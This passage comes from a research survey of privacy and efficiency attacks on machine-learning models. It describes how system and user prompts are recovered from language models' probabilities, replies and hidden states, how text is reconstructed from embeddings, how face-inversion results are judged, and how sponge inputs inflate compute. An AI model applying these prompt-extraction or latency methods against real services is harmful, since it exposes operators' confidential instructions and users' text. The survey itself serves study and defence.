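Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that most of those queries are unnecessary. Let *h* be the hidden state, with *D* numbers, and let *w*ᵢ be the model's fixed list of *D* weights for token *i*. The probability *p*ᵢ is proportional to e to the power *w*ᵢ · *h*, so for any two tokens

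log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ) · *h*

Each difference gives one linear equation in the *D* unknown numbers, so *D* + 1 probabilities are normally enough to determine *h* and therefore all the other probabilities. An attacker who doesn't know the weights still obtains *D* fixed linear combinations of the numbers in *h*, which work equally well as input to an inverter. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed from 100,277 to about 4,600.

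The attack, called PILS, uses the saving to collect probabilities for many successive tokens of the reply, because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. In one example, the inverter could identify the word "afraid" in the prompt only once the model was about to write "fear". Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with the 2023 attack and with output2prompt, a 2024 attack by Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov that uses only generated text. The table gives the share of prompts to Llama 2 Chat that each attack recovered exactly. Only the general instructions resemble the inverters' training data.

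| Attack | What the attacker sees | General instructions | Coding requests | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, best version | Probabilities for 1 token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| output2prompt | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | Probabilities for 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

For the smallest Llama 2 model, whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the 64 steps behind the best PILS result require more than 260,000 probabilities per prompt, about eight times as many as the 2023 attack. An attacker who had to find each probability by adjusting biases would need over four million queries. A provider can also block this route by removing the bias setting, though some users rely on it.

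Recovery was less successful with newer models and longer prompts. With the same inverter settings, PILS recovered 45% of general instructions from Llama 2 Chat but 33% from Llama 3 Instruct, which Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute to more robust safety and instruction training. System prompts were much harder to recover. The overlap between recovered and true tokens scored 38 and 34 out of 100 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 for general instructions.

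### Recovering a prompt from the reply alone

In 2023, text without probabilities seemed fairly safe, because an inverter that Morris and colleagues trained on sampled replies recovered no prompt exactly. They concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and always choose the most likely token. The later success of output2prompt weakens that advice, but that attack needs about 64 replies to the same hidden prompt to work well, according to *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026).

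In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover each user prompt from a single reply. Their method, Inv²A, uses a small encoder to convert the reply into vectors in the target model's internal format. The target model, with its parameters unchanged, then generates a prompt from those vectors. The encoder first learns to give similar vectors to different replies to the same prompt, so that chance differences in wording matter less. It then learns from pairs of replies and prompts.

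Across eight collections of user prompts, Inv²A recovered an average of 10.4% of prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt under the same conditions. GPT-4o recovered 4.3% when given just four examples of replies and their prompts. The two trained attacks, Inv²A and output2prompt, both worked better on replies generated at a low randomness setting than at a high one.

Inv²A recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, although the attacker could collect eight replies. But GPT-4o, which judged how closely the recovered prompts matched the originals, gave them a score of 94 out of 100. If that judgement is right, a company has little protection against an attacker learning what its instructions say, even though the attacker rarely recovers their exact wording. Inv²A needs the target model's parameters, so it works only on models that the attacker can download.

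The attack in *PTP* does not need the target model's parameters or probabilities. Suhail and colleagues had the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reversed the resulting texts, and trained a new model on them from scratch. Because the text runs backwards, the new model learns to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts and their replies, it can start from the end of a reply and write backwards until it has produced a prompt.

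The paper reports an "exact" score of 65 for a target with 0.6 billion parameters. This can't be the share of prompts recovered whole, because it is slightly higher than the paper's score for token overlap, and a perfectly recovered prompt would count fully towards both. The method scored 63 on BLEU, which counts short word sequences that two texts share, while the best version of output2prompt scored 41. But output2prompt was slightly ahead on the longest sequence of words in common, at 70 to 67. The method did much worse on replies from Llama 2, where its BLEU score fell to 17.

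Even a perfect inverter can't always identify the prompt from a short reply. As Ye and colleagues point out, "3-1" and "1+1" both lead to "2".

### Recovering text from embeddings

Companies store embeddings of text as well as of faces, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. A search system turns a question into an embedding and looks for the nearest embeddings in its database. Some companies send only the embeddings to an outside database service and keep the documents themselves, believing that nobody can read the numbers.

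Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this belief is wrong, at least for short texts. Their attacker has a stolen embedding and query access to the model that made it. The method, vec2text, looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

1. A trained model makes a first guess at the text from the embedding.
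2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding back.
3. A second trained model, the corrector, takes in the stolen embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. It then writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

Nearly all of the attack's success comes from the corrections. On Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right, but 50 rounds of correction recovered 41% of passages. Keeping several candidate texts at each round, instead of one, raised this to 92%. Longer texts are much harder to recover because the embedding stays the same size. With an OpenAI embedding model, the attack recovered 61% of texts of about 32 tokens but 8% of those of about 81 tokens.

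Recovering only part of a text can still do harm. One test of vec2text used hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names that other researchers had inserted. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) ran vec2text against newer commercial embedding models on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 18.5% and 31.6% from a Mistral model. For GTR-base, the older open model behind the 92% result, the rates were only 11.1% and 14.8%. The drop from 92% mostly reflects different kinds of text and a more limited attack, which made at most five corrections and kept one candidate at a time, rather than better protection. The high rate for health may come from stock phrases such as "What are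 the symptoms of", so it doesn't show that medical records are especially exposed.

Elaasar and Lopes took about two and a half days on five graphics processors to train the two vec2text models for the OpenAI embeddings. Zero2Text, an attack from 2026, avoids this training. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), Zero2Text uses an ordinary language model to propose sentences. To score them, it learns during the attack how to convert the attacker's own embeddings into the victim's format. It still needs query access to the victim's embedding model.

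### Different prompts almost surely give different hidden states

All these inverters make educated guesses. An attacker with the model's hidden states can do better, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Several parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models, are not injective on their own. For example, one step rescales its input, so two vectors that differ only in scale can come out the same. The paper proves that, even so, the whole model almost surely gives a different hidden state at the last token for every different prompt:

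*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*; θ) ≠ *r*(*s*′; θ), with probability one

Here *s* and *s*′ are prompts, θ stands for the model's parameters, and *r* is the last token's hidden state in the final layer. The proof considers the squared distance between the two prompts' hidden states as a function of the parameters. This function is real-analytic (extremely smooth), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a randomly chosen point has no chance of landing on it. The proof rules out the first case by constructing parameters that give the two prompts different hidden states. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, their combined thin sets are still thin. A model with random initial parameters therefore starts outside them, and the proof then shows that ordinary training steps can't squeeze a spread-out range of possible parameters into such a thin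 set.

The result assumes a limited prompt length, smooth components, random initial parameters and a finite number of standard training steps. It also treats parameters as exact real numbers, whereas computers store them with limited precision. Someone could deliberately break the guarantee, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) notes that it may also fail when training uses low-precision numbers or clips large updates, as real training often does.

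The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart two hidden states are, and a difference too small for the computer to store would be useless to an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models. No pair was closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.62. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits produced no matches either. Von Strauss did find a few identical pairs after rounding the hidden states themselves to 4 bits, but none at 8 bits.

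### Recovering the exact prompt, one token at a time

The recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's parameters and the hidden state at every position of the prompt, from any one layer. The hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs the model on possible first tokens until one gives the observed first hidden state, then keeps that token and does the same for the second, and so on. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes at most 640,000 trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of that length.

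In practice, SIPIT needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour. Ten of these prompts were random strings of tokens, which an inverter that relies on typical language would struggle to guess. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with parameters rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens in about nine minutes each.

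### Why hidden states are much harder to get than replies

A chatbot's user sees only the tokens that the model outputs. To produce each token, the model reduces thousands of numbers to a single token, which discards the small differences that identify the prompt. The injectivity theorem applies to the numbers before that step, so it doesn't imply that anyone can recover a prompt from a reply.

An attacker who knows the model's weights and collects enough exact next-token probabilities can use the equation behind PILS to work out the final hidden state after the last token of the prompt. In theory, that state identifies the whole prompt. But SIPIT also needs the states at all the earlier positions, which the probabilities for the reply don't provide. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient method for recovering the prompt from the last state alone.

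Ordinary services don't return hidden states to users, and the operator of the machine that computes them usually has the prompt anyway. The danger arises when hidden states are sent or stored without the text, for example if a server leaks its cache of them. In collaborative inference, a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a cloud server, partly to keep the text on the phone. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes attacks on this arrangement by a server that has the model's parameters and by an outsider who doesn't. The server searches for the input vectors that best reproduce the hidden states, then converts them to tokens. The outsider trains a translation model on similar texts to turn the hidden states back into text.

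In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues reply that this reasoning doesn't extend to hidden states, which encode a user's exact words. They argue that anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should have the same duties as someone handling the prompt itself.

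### Shared gradients and memorised text

Gradient inversion reconstructs training data from the updates that participants share in federated learning. Hospitals, for example, can train a common model this way without pooling their records. Each computes gradients on its own data and sends only those to a central server. Whoever runs the server can start from random data and adjust it until it produces the same gradients, as in Deep Leakage from Gradients, the first attack of this kind. Sometimes they can calculate the data directly. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* that, for a single example, dividing a fully connected layer's weight gradients by the matching bias gradient gives the layer's input. Their algorithms extend direct calculation to convolutional layers, which are common in image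 models, and to small batches of images.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists training-data extraction, in which a model reproduces memorised text, separately from model inversion. In extraction, the attacker writes the prompt and tries to get someone else's text in the reply. That text is stored in the model's parameters and available to anyone who finds a prompt that triggers it. In prompt inversion, the secret is the prompt itself, which need not have been in the training data. Removing a document from the training set therefore doesn't protect a user who pastes it into a chat. If the model has already memorised a passage, it stays memorised even after the user deletes a chat containing it.

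## How much does model inversion reveal, and what limits it?

An inversion attack can correctly infer something about a person either because the model retained information from that person's record or because it learned a pattern that holds for everyone like them. Most of the warfarin attack's gain came from such a pattern. Protecting individual records does nothing to prevent leaks from these general patterns.

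### The objection that inversion is ordinary statistics

Some researchers don't count the second kind as a privacy breach. Frank McSherry, one of the four researchers who introduced differential privacy in 2006, argued in a 2016 blog post that this sort of statistical inference is simply science. A study that links smoking to lung cancer lets an insurer draw conclusions about every smoker, but few people would say the study leaked the smokers' medical records.

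Jayaraman and Evans (2022) tested this objection experimentally in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*. Imputation is a routine statistical method for filling a gap in a record from its other fields. An imputer picks the value *t* that maximises P(*t* | known fields), without using the model under attack. If an attack does no better than an imputer with the same background data, the attacker has learned nothing extra from the model.

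By this test, the existing black-box attacks achieved very little. On US census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82% and the best black-box attack 83%. Several attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value.

Average accuracy can hide how well an attack works on people with a less common value, so Jayaraman and Evans also set a narrower task. From 10,000 patients in a set of Texas hospital records, the attacker had to name the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, because that was the share of patients who were Hispanic. The table shows how often the attacker's picks were right, by the number of other records from the same population the attacker already had.

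| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and query access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's parameters | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The white-box attacker used their own records to find neurons, the small computing units inside the model, whose activity tracked ethnicity, and then used those neurons to classify the targets. This gave no clear advantage to an attacker with 5,000 records, but an attacker with only 50 did much better with the model than without it, because the model made up for the missing data. Query access helped less, and most of its gains were within the margin of error.

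The gap was wider on the census data, where the task was to find Asian respondents. With 500 records, imputation was right 25% of the time and the white-box attack alone was right 82% of the time. But imputation was right 55% of the time with only 50 records, so part of the gap may come from a badly trained imputer.

Even the white-box attack seems to have extracted facts about the population. After Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 most exposed patients from the hospital data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed.

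There are two replies to McSherry. Graham Cormode argued in 2011 that a population-level inference is a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about an individual, whether or not that person's data was used. Jayaraman and Evans take a position between McSherry's and Cormode's. They argue that releasing a model adds no risk if the population statistics are already public, but often they aren't, and then the model may be the attacker's best source. They add that people can avoid leaks that depend on their own data by withholding it, but can't avoid inferences drawn from population statistics.

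The objection is strong against black-box attacks in which a well-informed attacker infers a single attribute, but it doesn't apply to every attack. The 2015 white-box attack on decision trees was much more precise for survey respondents in the training data than for other people, which general statistics can't explain. An imputer also can't work out what a named stranger looks like from facts about faces in general. For faces, the harder question is whether the reconstruction looks like the person.

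### How researchers decide that a face is a match

Researchers produce thousands of reconstructions, too many for people to check, so they usually use a second classifier to judge them, as in the tests of PPA and PPDG. This classifier has a different design from the attacked model but is trained on photographs of the same people. Researchers reason that a picture that merely exploits a quirk of the attacked model shouldn't fool the second one.

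Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that the classifier used to evaluate an attack often accepts pictures that a person would not recognise as the target. Two classifiers that learn the same task from the same photographs tend to share quirks. Because an attack searches for whatever earns a high score from the attacked model, it can produce an unrecognisable picture that both models label as the target. Security researchers already called such an input a Type I adversarial example.

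To test this, Ho and colleagues collected reconstructions that did not resemble their targets. The second classifier still accepted 89% of them, compared with 0.9% of photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name. Some of the reconstructions may have partly resembled their targets, though, so photographs of lookalikes would have made a fairer comparison than random strangers.

They then replaced the second classifier with Gemini 2.0, a Google model that handles both images and text. Gemini compared each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and answered whether they showed the same person. On real photographs, it correctly said yes to 94% of matching pairs and wrongly said yes to 4% of the others. The researchers used it to rescore attacks in 27 set-ups, including these:

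| Attack | Private photographs | Photographs behind the generator | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% |

FFHQ is a large public collection of face photographs, and MetFaces consists of faces from works of art. When Gemini was used to evaluate the attacks, none reached 80% in any of the 27 set-ups.

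The paper also reports false-positive rates as high as 99%. This means the second classifier accepted 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected, not that 99% of the reported successes were false. In the first row of the table, the second classifier accepted about 914 of every 1,000 reconstructions, and Gemini recognised the target in 268 of those.

Gemini can be wrong too, so the researchers had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Against these judgements, the second classifier's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%. The human judgements therefore support the main criticism, but 43.7% is far below the rates of 80% or more in many of the set-ups that Gemini judged. The sample was small, mixed ten set-ups and left out the pictures people disagreed on most, so it can't establish how large the error is.

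A second classifier can also miss real likenesses. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, scored the same pictures with two versions of the usual second classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a model rely more on features that people can see. For reconstructions from an undefended model, the success rate was 82% according to the ordinary version and 46% according to the adversarially trained version. For reconstructions from a model that had also undergone strong adversarial training, the figures were 43% and 90%. Smith and colleagues treat neither version as the truth. A success rate from a single classifier could be tens of points too high or too low.

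### What an attacker needs, and whether anyone has done it

The number of queries an attacker needs depends mostly on how much they want to recover. Jin and colleagues inferred a patient's age from a health model's yes-or-no answers with at most 100 queries, by repeatedly halving the range of possible ages. But the attacker had to know every other field in the patient's record. Reconstructing a face takes thousands of queries even with SMILE, while a white-box attacker needs none.

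In the rescored results, face attacks also worked better when the generator's training pictures closely resembled the private photographs. PLG-MI's success fell from 74% to 48% when its generator was trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA, the collection that also contained the private photographs. IF-GMI almost never produced a likeness when its generator was trained on faces from works of art. An attacker who knows little about the private photographs' lighting, framing and other features will probably do worse than the headline figures suggest.

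MITRE's ATLAS catalogue grades model inversion as "Feasible", below "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Researchers ran all the experiments described here, usually on models they had trained themselves on public collections of celebrity photographs, and none documents a criminal case. This is only weak evidence of safety, because a white-box attack leaves no trace on the victim's servers, and someone whose face had been reconstructed would have no obvious way to find out.

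### Returning less information and limiting queries

The simplest defence is to round the confidence scores. If a small change to a picture raises a score from 0.4312 to 0.4314, a service that returns two decimal places will give 0.43 both times, and the attacker learns nothing from that step. Rounding may do little harm to honest users, since a doctor can still tell 0.9 from 0.5. But an attacker can make changes large enough to shift the rounded score, which is easier when searching a generator's inputs than when adjusting single pixels.

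Returning only the label is the extreme form of rounding confidence scores, but label-only attacks such as BREP-MI still work against it. Withholding the scores also deprives some users of information they need.

Query limits work better against some attacks than others. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, RLBMI would need 80 days to reconstruct one face, but SMILE would need four. An attacker with several accounts could divide those times by the number of accounts. No practical limit would stop the attacks on decision trees, which needed only a few queries per person. Rounding and query limits don't affect an attacker who has the model's parameters.

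### Training a model to reveal less

Other defences change the model itself, so they can also work against white-box attackers. MID trains the classifier to minimise

prediction error + λ × I(*x*; *f*(*x*))

where I(*x*; *f*(*x*)) is the mutual information between input and output, a measure of how much the output reveals about the input, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. BiDO applies a similar penalty to the model's internal values, while preserving what they reveal about the correct label. TL-DMI takes a model already trained on public data and retrains only its later layers on the private photographs, so the early layers never learn from them.

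Several newer defences interfere with the attacker's search. NegLS changes the training labels, which suppresses the gradients the attack relies on. Trap-MID plants a decoy pattern that scores highly without resembling the person. RoLSS removes some of the shortcuts between layers that help gradients pass through a deep network.

Researchers had mostly tested these defences against PPA with its published settings. Smith and colleagues adjusted the attacker's search, making the steps ten times larger at the start and changing the identity loss. With the common cross-entropy loss, the push on the target's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's confidence in the target, so it fades as *p* approaches 1. One version of their loss replaces the 1 with about 1.05, which keeps some push even at full confidence. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 classifier of FaceScrub faces,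 as evaluated by the ordinary second classifier.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Success of standard PPA | Success of best attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS | 88.6% | 47.4% | 63.1% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |

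NegLS appeared to be the best defence in the table only against the original attack. Much of its apparent protection came from stalling one particular search, while the information stayed in the model. The change was smaller on CelebA, where the adjusted attack raised success against NegLS only from 34% to 36%. The loss of accuracy from a defence also varies by dataset. RoLSS lowered accuracy by about 6 points on FaceScrub but by 31 points on CelebA.

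The choice of judge also changes the ranking of defences. When Ho and colleagues tested TL-DMI on a similar network, it cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 34% according to the second classifier, but only from 29% to 25% according to Gemini. By Gemini's measure, the defence had mainly prevented false positives. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections by having Gemini or human judges score the adjusted attacks.

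A defence of this kind may also weaken a model in a way that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that the more MID, BiDO and TL-DMI reduced leakage, the easier it became to fool the classifier with tiny alterations to its input. The proposed explanation is that these defences lead a model to rely on patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people. An attacker can then recover less of a recognisable face from the model, but can disturb those patterns without visibly changing the picture. For the mole classifier, this would mean gaining some confidentiality but losing some integrity.

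Smith and colleagues found that the same trade-off largely holds for the newer defences once the attack is adjusted. They also tested AT-AT, a training method that deliberately makes a model easier to fool. It limited the attack's success to 5.8% with a model accuracy of 94.1%, and none of their adjustments made the attack more successful. AT-AT is a research tool, not a practical defence, but the result supports the explanation. It is not yet known whether any practical defence can avoid the trade-off.

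### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a result. A randomised training algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained models,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each training example's gradient and adds random noise.

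The definition implies a limit on reconstruction. Let *q* be the chance that an attack would reconstruct a certain person's record from a model trained without it. If the record is included in training, the same attack succeeds with a chance of at most exp(ε) × *q* + δ. If *q* is one in a thousand and ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 in a thousand, plus δ. At ε = 8, exp(ε) is about 2,981 and the limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees no protection. But if the record is so detailed that *q* is one in a billion, the limit at ε = 8 is only about three in a million, plus δ. A fairly weak setting can therefore make exact reconstruction of a complex record very unlikely while guaranteeing little protection for a simple yes-or-no attribute.

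The guarantee covers one record, but a face classifier trains on several photographs of each person. For a person with seven photographs and δ = 0, the factor is exp(7ε), or about 1,097 at ε = 1.

The limit is also relative to *q*, which includes everything an attacker could learn from a model trained on other people. This is intentional. Cynthia Dwork's *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis* gives the aim as revealing accurate statistics about a group while preserving the privacy of its members. When Jayaraman and Evans trained their models with ε = 1, the white-box attack was as successful as before on the hospital records and slightly more successful on the census records. It also worked equally well on people inside and outside the training data, as the theory predicts.

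Fredrikson and colleagues found that differential privacy could stop the warfarin attack, but the risk of harming patients with wrong doses was too high. This is probably because the attack and the dosing advice depend on the same link between gene and dose, so adding enough noise to hide the link also makes the advice unreliable.

### Making answers stable when the model is used

In January 2026, Jin and colleagues proposed Robust Privacy, which changes how the service answers queries but not how the model is trained. For each query, the service runs the model on *N* copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input then rarely change the answer, so an attacker learns little by querying similar inputs.

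The method can certify that every input within a distance *R* of the query would get the same label. For noise of standard deviation σ,

*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

Here *p*ₐ is a lower bound on how often the winning label comes up under noise, *p*ᵦ is an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If *p*ₐ is 0.9, *p*ᵦ is 0.1 and σ is 0.05, then *R* is about 0.064. The certificate can fail with probability α. When α is 0.01, an attacker who sees the label and guesses which of two inputs within distance *R* produced it is right at most 50.5% of the time.

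In the age experiment, an unprotected answer typically left the attacker with a range of 23.5 years. The strongest setting widened it to 30 years, but accuracy fell from 100% to 84% and each query took 5,000 runs of the model. The results against BREP-MI were better, with 100 runs per query:

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Replacing some labels at random | 95.4% | 71% |
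| DP-SGD, least noise | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 61.7% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| Robust Privacy, σ = 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

The comparison provides little evidence about differential privacy as a guarantee, because ε ranged from about 3 million to 115 million, and the formal limit is meaningless at those values. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that stronger noise would mainly have reduced DP-SGD's accuracy further.

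Robust Privacy's own figures against BREP-MI are measurements, not guarantees. The service in this test returned a label for every query without checking whether it could certify the answer. The test also ran the attack with its recommended settings and did not include a version redesigned for the defence, for example one that probes at distances greater than *R*. After what happened to NegLS, that is a serious gap. The method can't help against someone who has the parameters, because they can run the model without the noise. It also multiplies the computation for every request by 100, which would make the service much easier to overload.

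## How can one input make a model slow or power-hungry?

A latency attack relies on some requests needing more computation than others. The attacker looks for an input that is no larger than an ordinary one but takes the model much more time or energy to process. Robust Privacy, by contrast, increases the computation for every request by the same factor.

Such inputs exist because engineers design systems to skip unnecessary work, and the amount skipped depends on the input. A chip may skip multiplications by zero, and a network may stop early once it is confident of its answer. Providers count on these savings because they plan their capacity and prices around average use. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "energy gap" for the difference between average and worst-case performance on inputs of the same size.

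### Measuring the amplification factor

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, define the amplification factor as

AF = *M*(attack input) / median of *M*(matched ordinary inputs)

Here *M* is whatever the researcher measures, such as time, energy or the number of tokens generated. The ordinary inputs must run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and load, and must be similar in task and length.

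Suppose a translator takes 20, 22, 25, 30 and 90 milliseconds to process five ordinary sentences, and 500 milliseconds to process an attack sentence of the same length. The median for the ordinary sentences is 25 milliseconds, so the amplification factor is 20. The factor would be 25 if the attack were compared with only the fastest sentence, and 5.6 if it were compared with only the slowest.

If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the unaltered original is the right baseline. Researchers also shouldn't choose a baseline that matches the attack on the quantity the attack increases. An attack that lengthens a model's answers would look harmless next to ordinary requests that produced equally long answers. A very small baseline can exaggerate an attack by turning a short delay into an enormous ratio.

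The factor by which an input increases one quantity may also be a poor guide to how much it increases another. For example, doubling the number of multiplications doesn't double the response time if the chip spends most of that time fetching data from memory.

### Sponge examples on language models

Shumailov and colleagues found inputs, called sponge examples, that raised the energy use and response time of some language models by a factor of about 30. They searched for them with a genetic algorithm, as the black-box version of MIRROR does. Unlike MIRROR, they started from random texts of a fixed length and bred each new pool from the 10% that took the most energy or time. An attacker who can query the model can rank the texts by response time.

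Two texts with the same number of characters can require different amounts of work because a common word is often a single token, while the model splits an unfamiliar one into several. In the paper's example, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" takes four tokens, and one typing error raises that to seven. A translation model computes each output token from the whole input and the output so far, so the work grows roughly with the product of the input and output lengths. If an attack triples the input tokens and makes the output ten times as long, the work rises about thirtyfold.

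The table shows how much more energy and time sponge examples took than natural text of the same length on a graphics processor.

| Task | Characters | Energy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 15 | 1.1× | 0.9× |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| Translating English to French | 15 | 4.3× | 3.9× |
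| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 30.8× | 26.5× |
| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 26.4× | 22.9× |

The often-quoted factor of 30 is near the top of a wide range. Random strings had some of the same effect without any search. On the pronoun task, processing them took 13.5 times as much energy as processing natural text.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute most of the increase to extra tokens, which attackers also exploit when they make a chatbot write very long answers. Preventing the chip from skipping zeros contributed much less to the language results, although sponge examples are often described as an attack on that ability.

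The researchers also attacked the translator on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, without knowing anything about its design. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest 50-character sponge example took 6 seconds, a long time for a server to spend on such a short input. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. The factor of 6,000 isn't comparable with those in the table, because it compares the worst attack input with an average ordinary one and the baseline is tiny. The researchers made about 200,000 queries in all, and reported the weakness to Microsoft.

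An attacker who can't query the target has to reuse sponge examples found on another model, which works less well. Examples made for one English-to-German model increased the energy use and running time of three other translation models by factors of 1.6 to 3.3, compared with 26 to 43 on the original model.

### Why image classifiers lose so little

Image classifiers usually crop or scale every picture to a fixed size and return a fixed number of scores, so an attacker can't add tokens or lengthen the output. The main target is instead activation sparsity, the share of zeros among the numbers that pass between a network's layers.

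Most of these zeros come from a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer multiplies each number, or activation, by a weight. If the activation is zero, the product is zero, so some specialised chips skip the multiplication and the memory access that goes with it. Skipping the memory access saves more energy. In their simulator, Shumailov and colleagues assume that a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and that fetching a number from main memory uses 1,950.

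An input that produces fewer zeros removes some of this saving, so the extra energy it can consume is limited to the amount saved. In the simulator, a ResNet-18 classifier that skipped zeros used 87.1% of the energy it would have used without skipping. Even an input that produced no zeros could therefore raise the classifier's energy use by a factor of only about 1.15 (1 / 0.871). The stronger of the two sponge attacks raised it by a factor of 1.03.

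Shumailov and colleagues put the increase across seven image classifiers at 1–3%, though their detailed results include one of 3.6%. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024) also gives 3% as the largest increase from sponge examples on image classifiers. The differences were too small to observe reliably on graphics processors, whose standard software generally doesn't skip scattered zeros anyway.

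*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) attributes the weak effect to the fact that most images already produce mostly non-zero activations. The ResNet-18 results fit this explanation. The share of non-zero values immediately after ReLU rose by 15%, but the share across the whole network rose by only 3%, about as much as energy use did.

Gu and colleagues write that te Lintelo's team could not reproduce the original results. But Müller and Quiring (2024) rebuilt both original image attacks in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, and their average shares of non-zero activations differed from the published ones by only 0.038 and 0.023.

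They also worked out why the most expensive pictures have large areas of flat colour. The first layers of a classifier apply filters that respond to patterns such as edges. A flat picture has few patterns, so nearly all the responses are close to zero. Before ReLU, a step called batch normalisation rescales and shifts the responses. With a positive scale γ and a shift β, a response stays positive only if it is greater than the threshold

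θ = μ − β × *s* / γ

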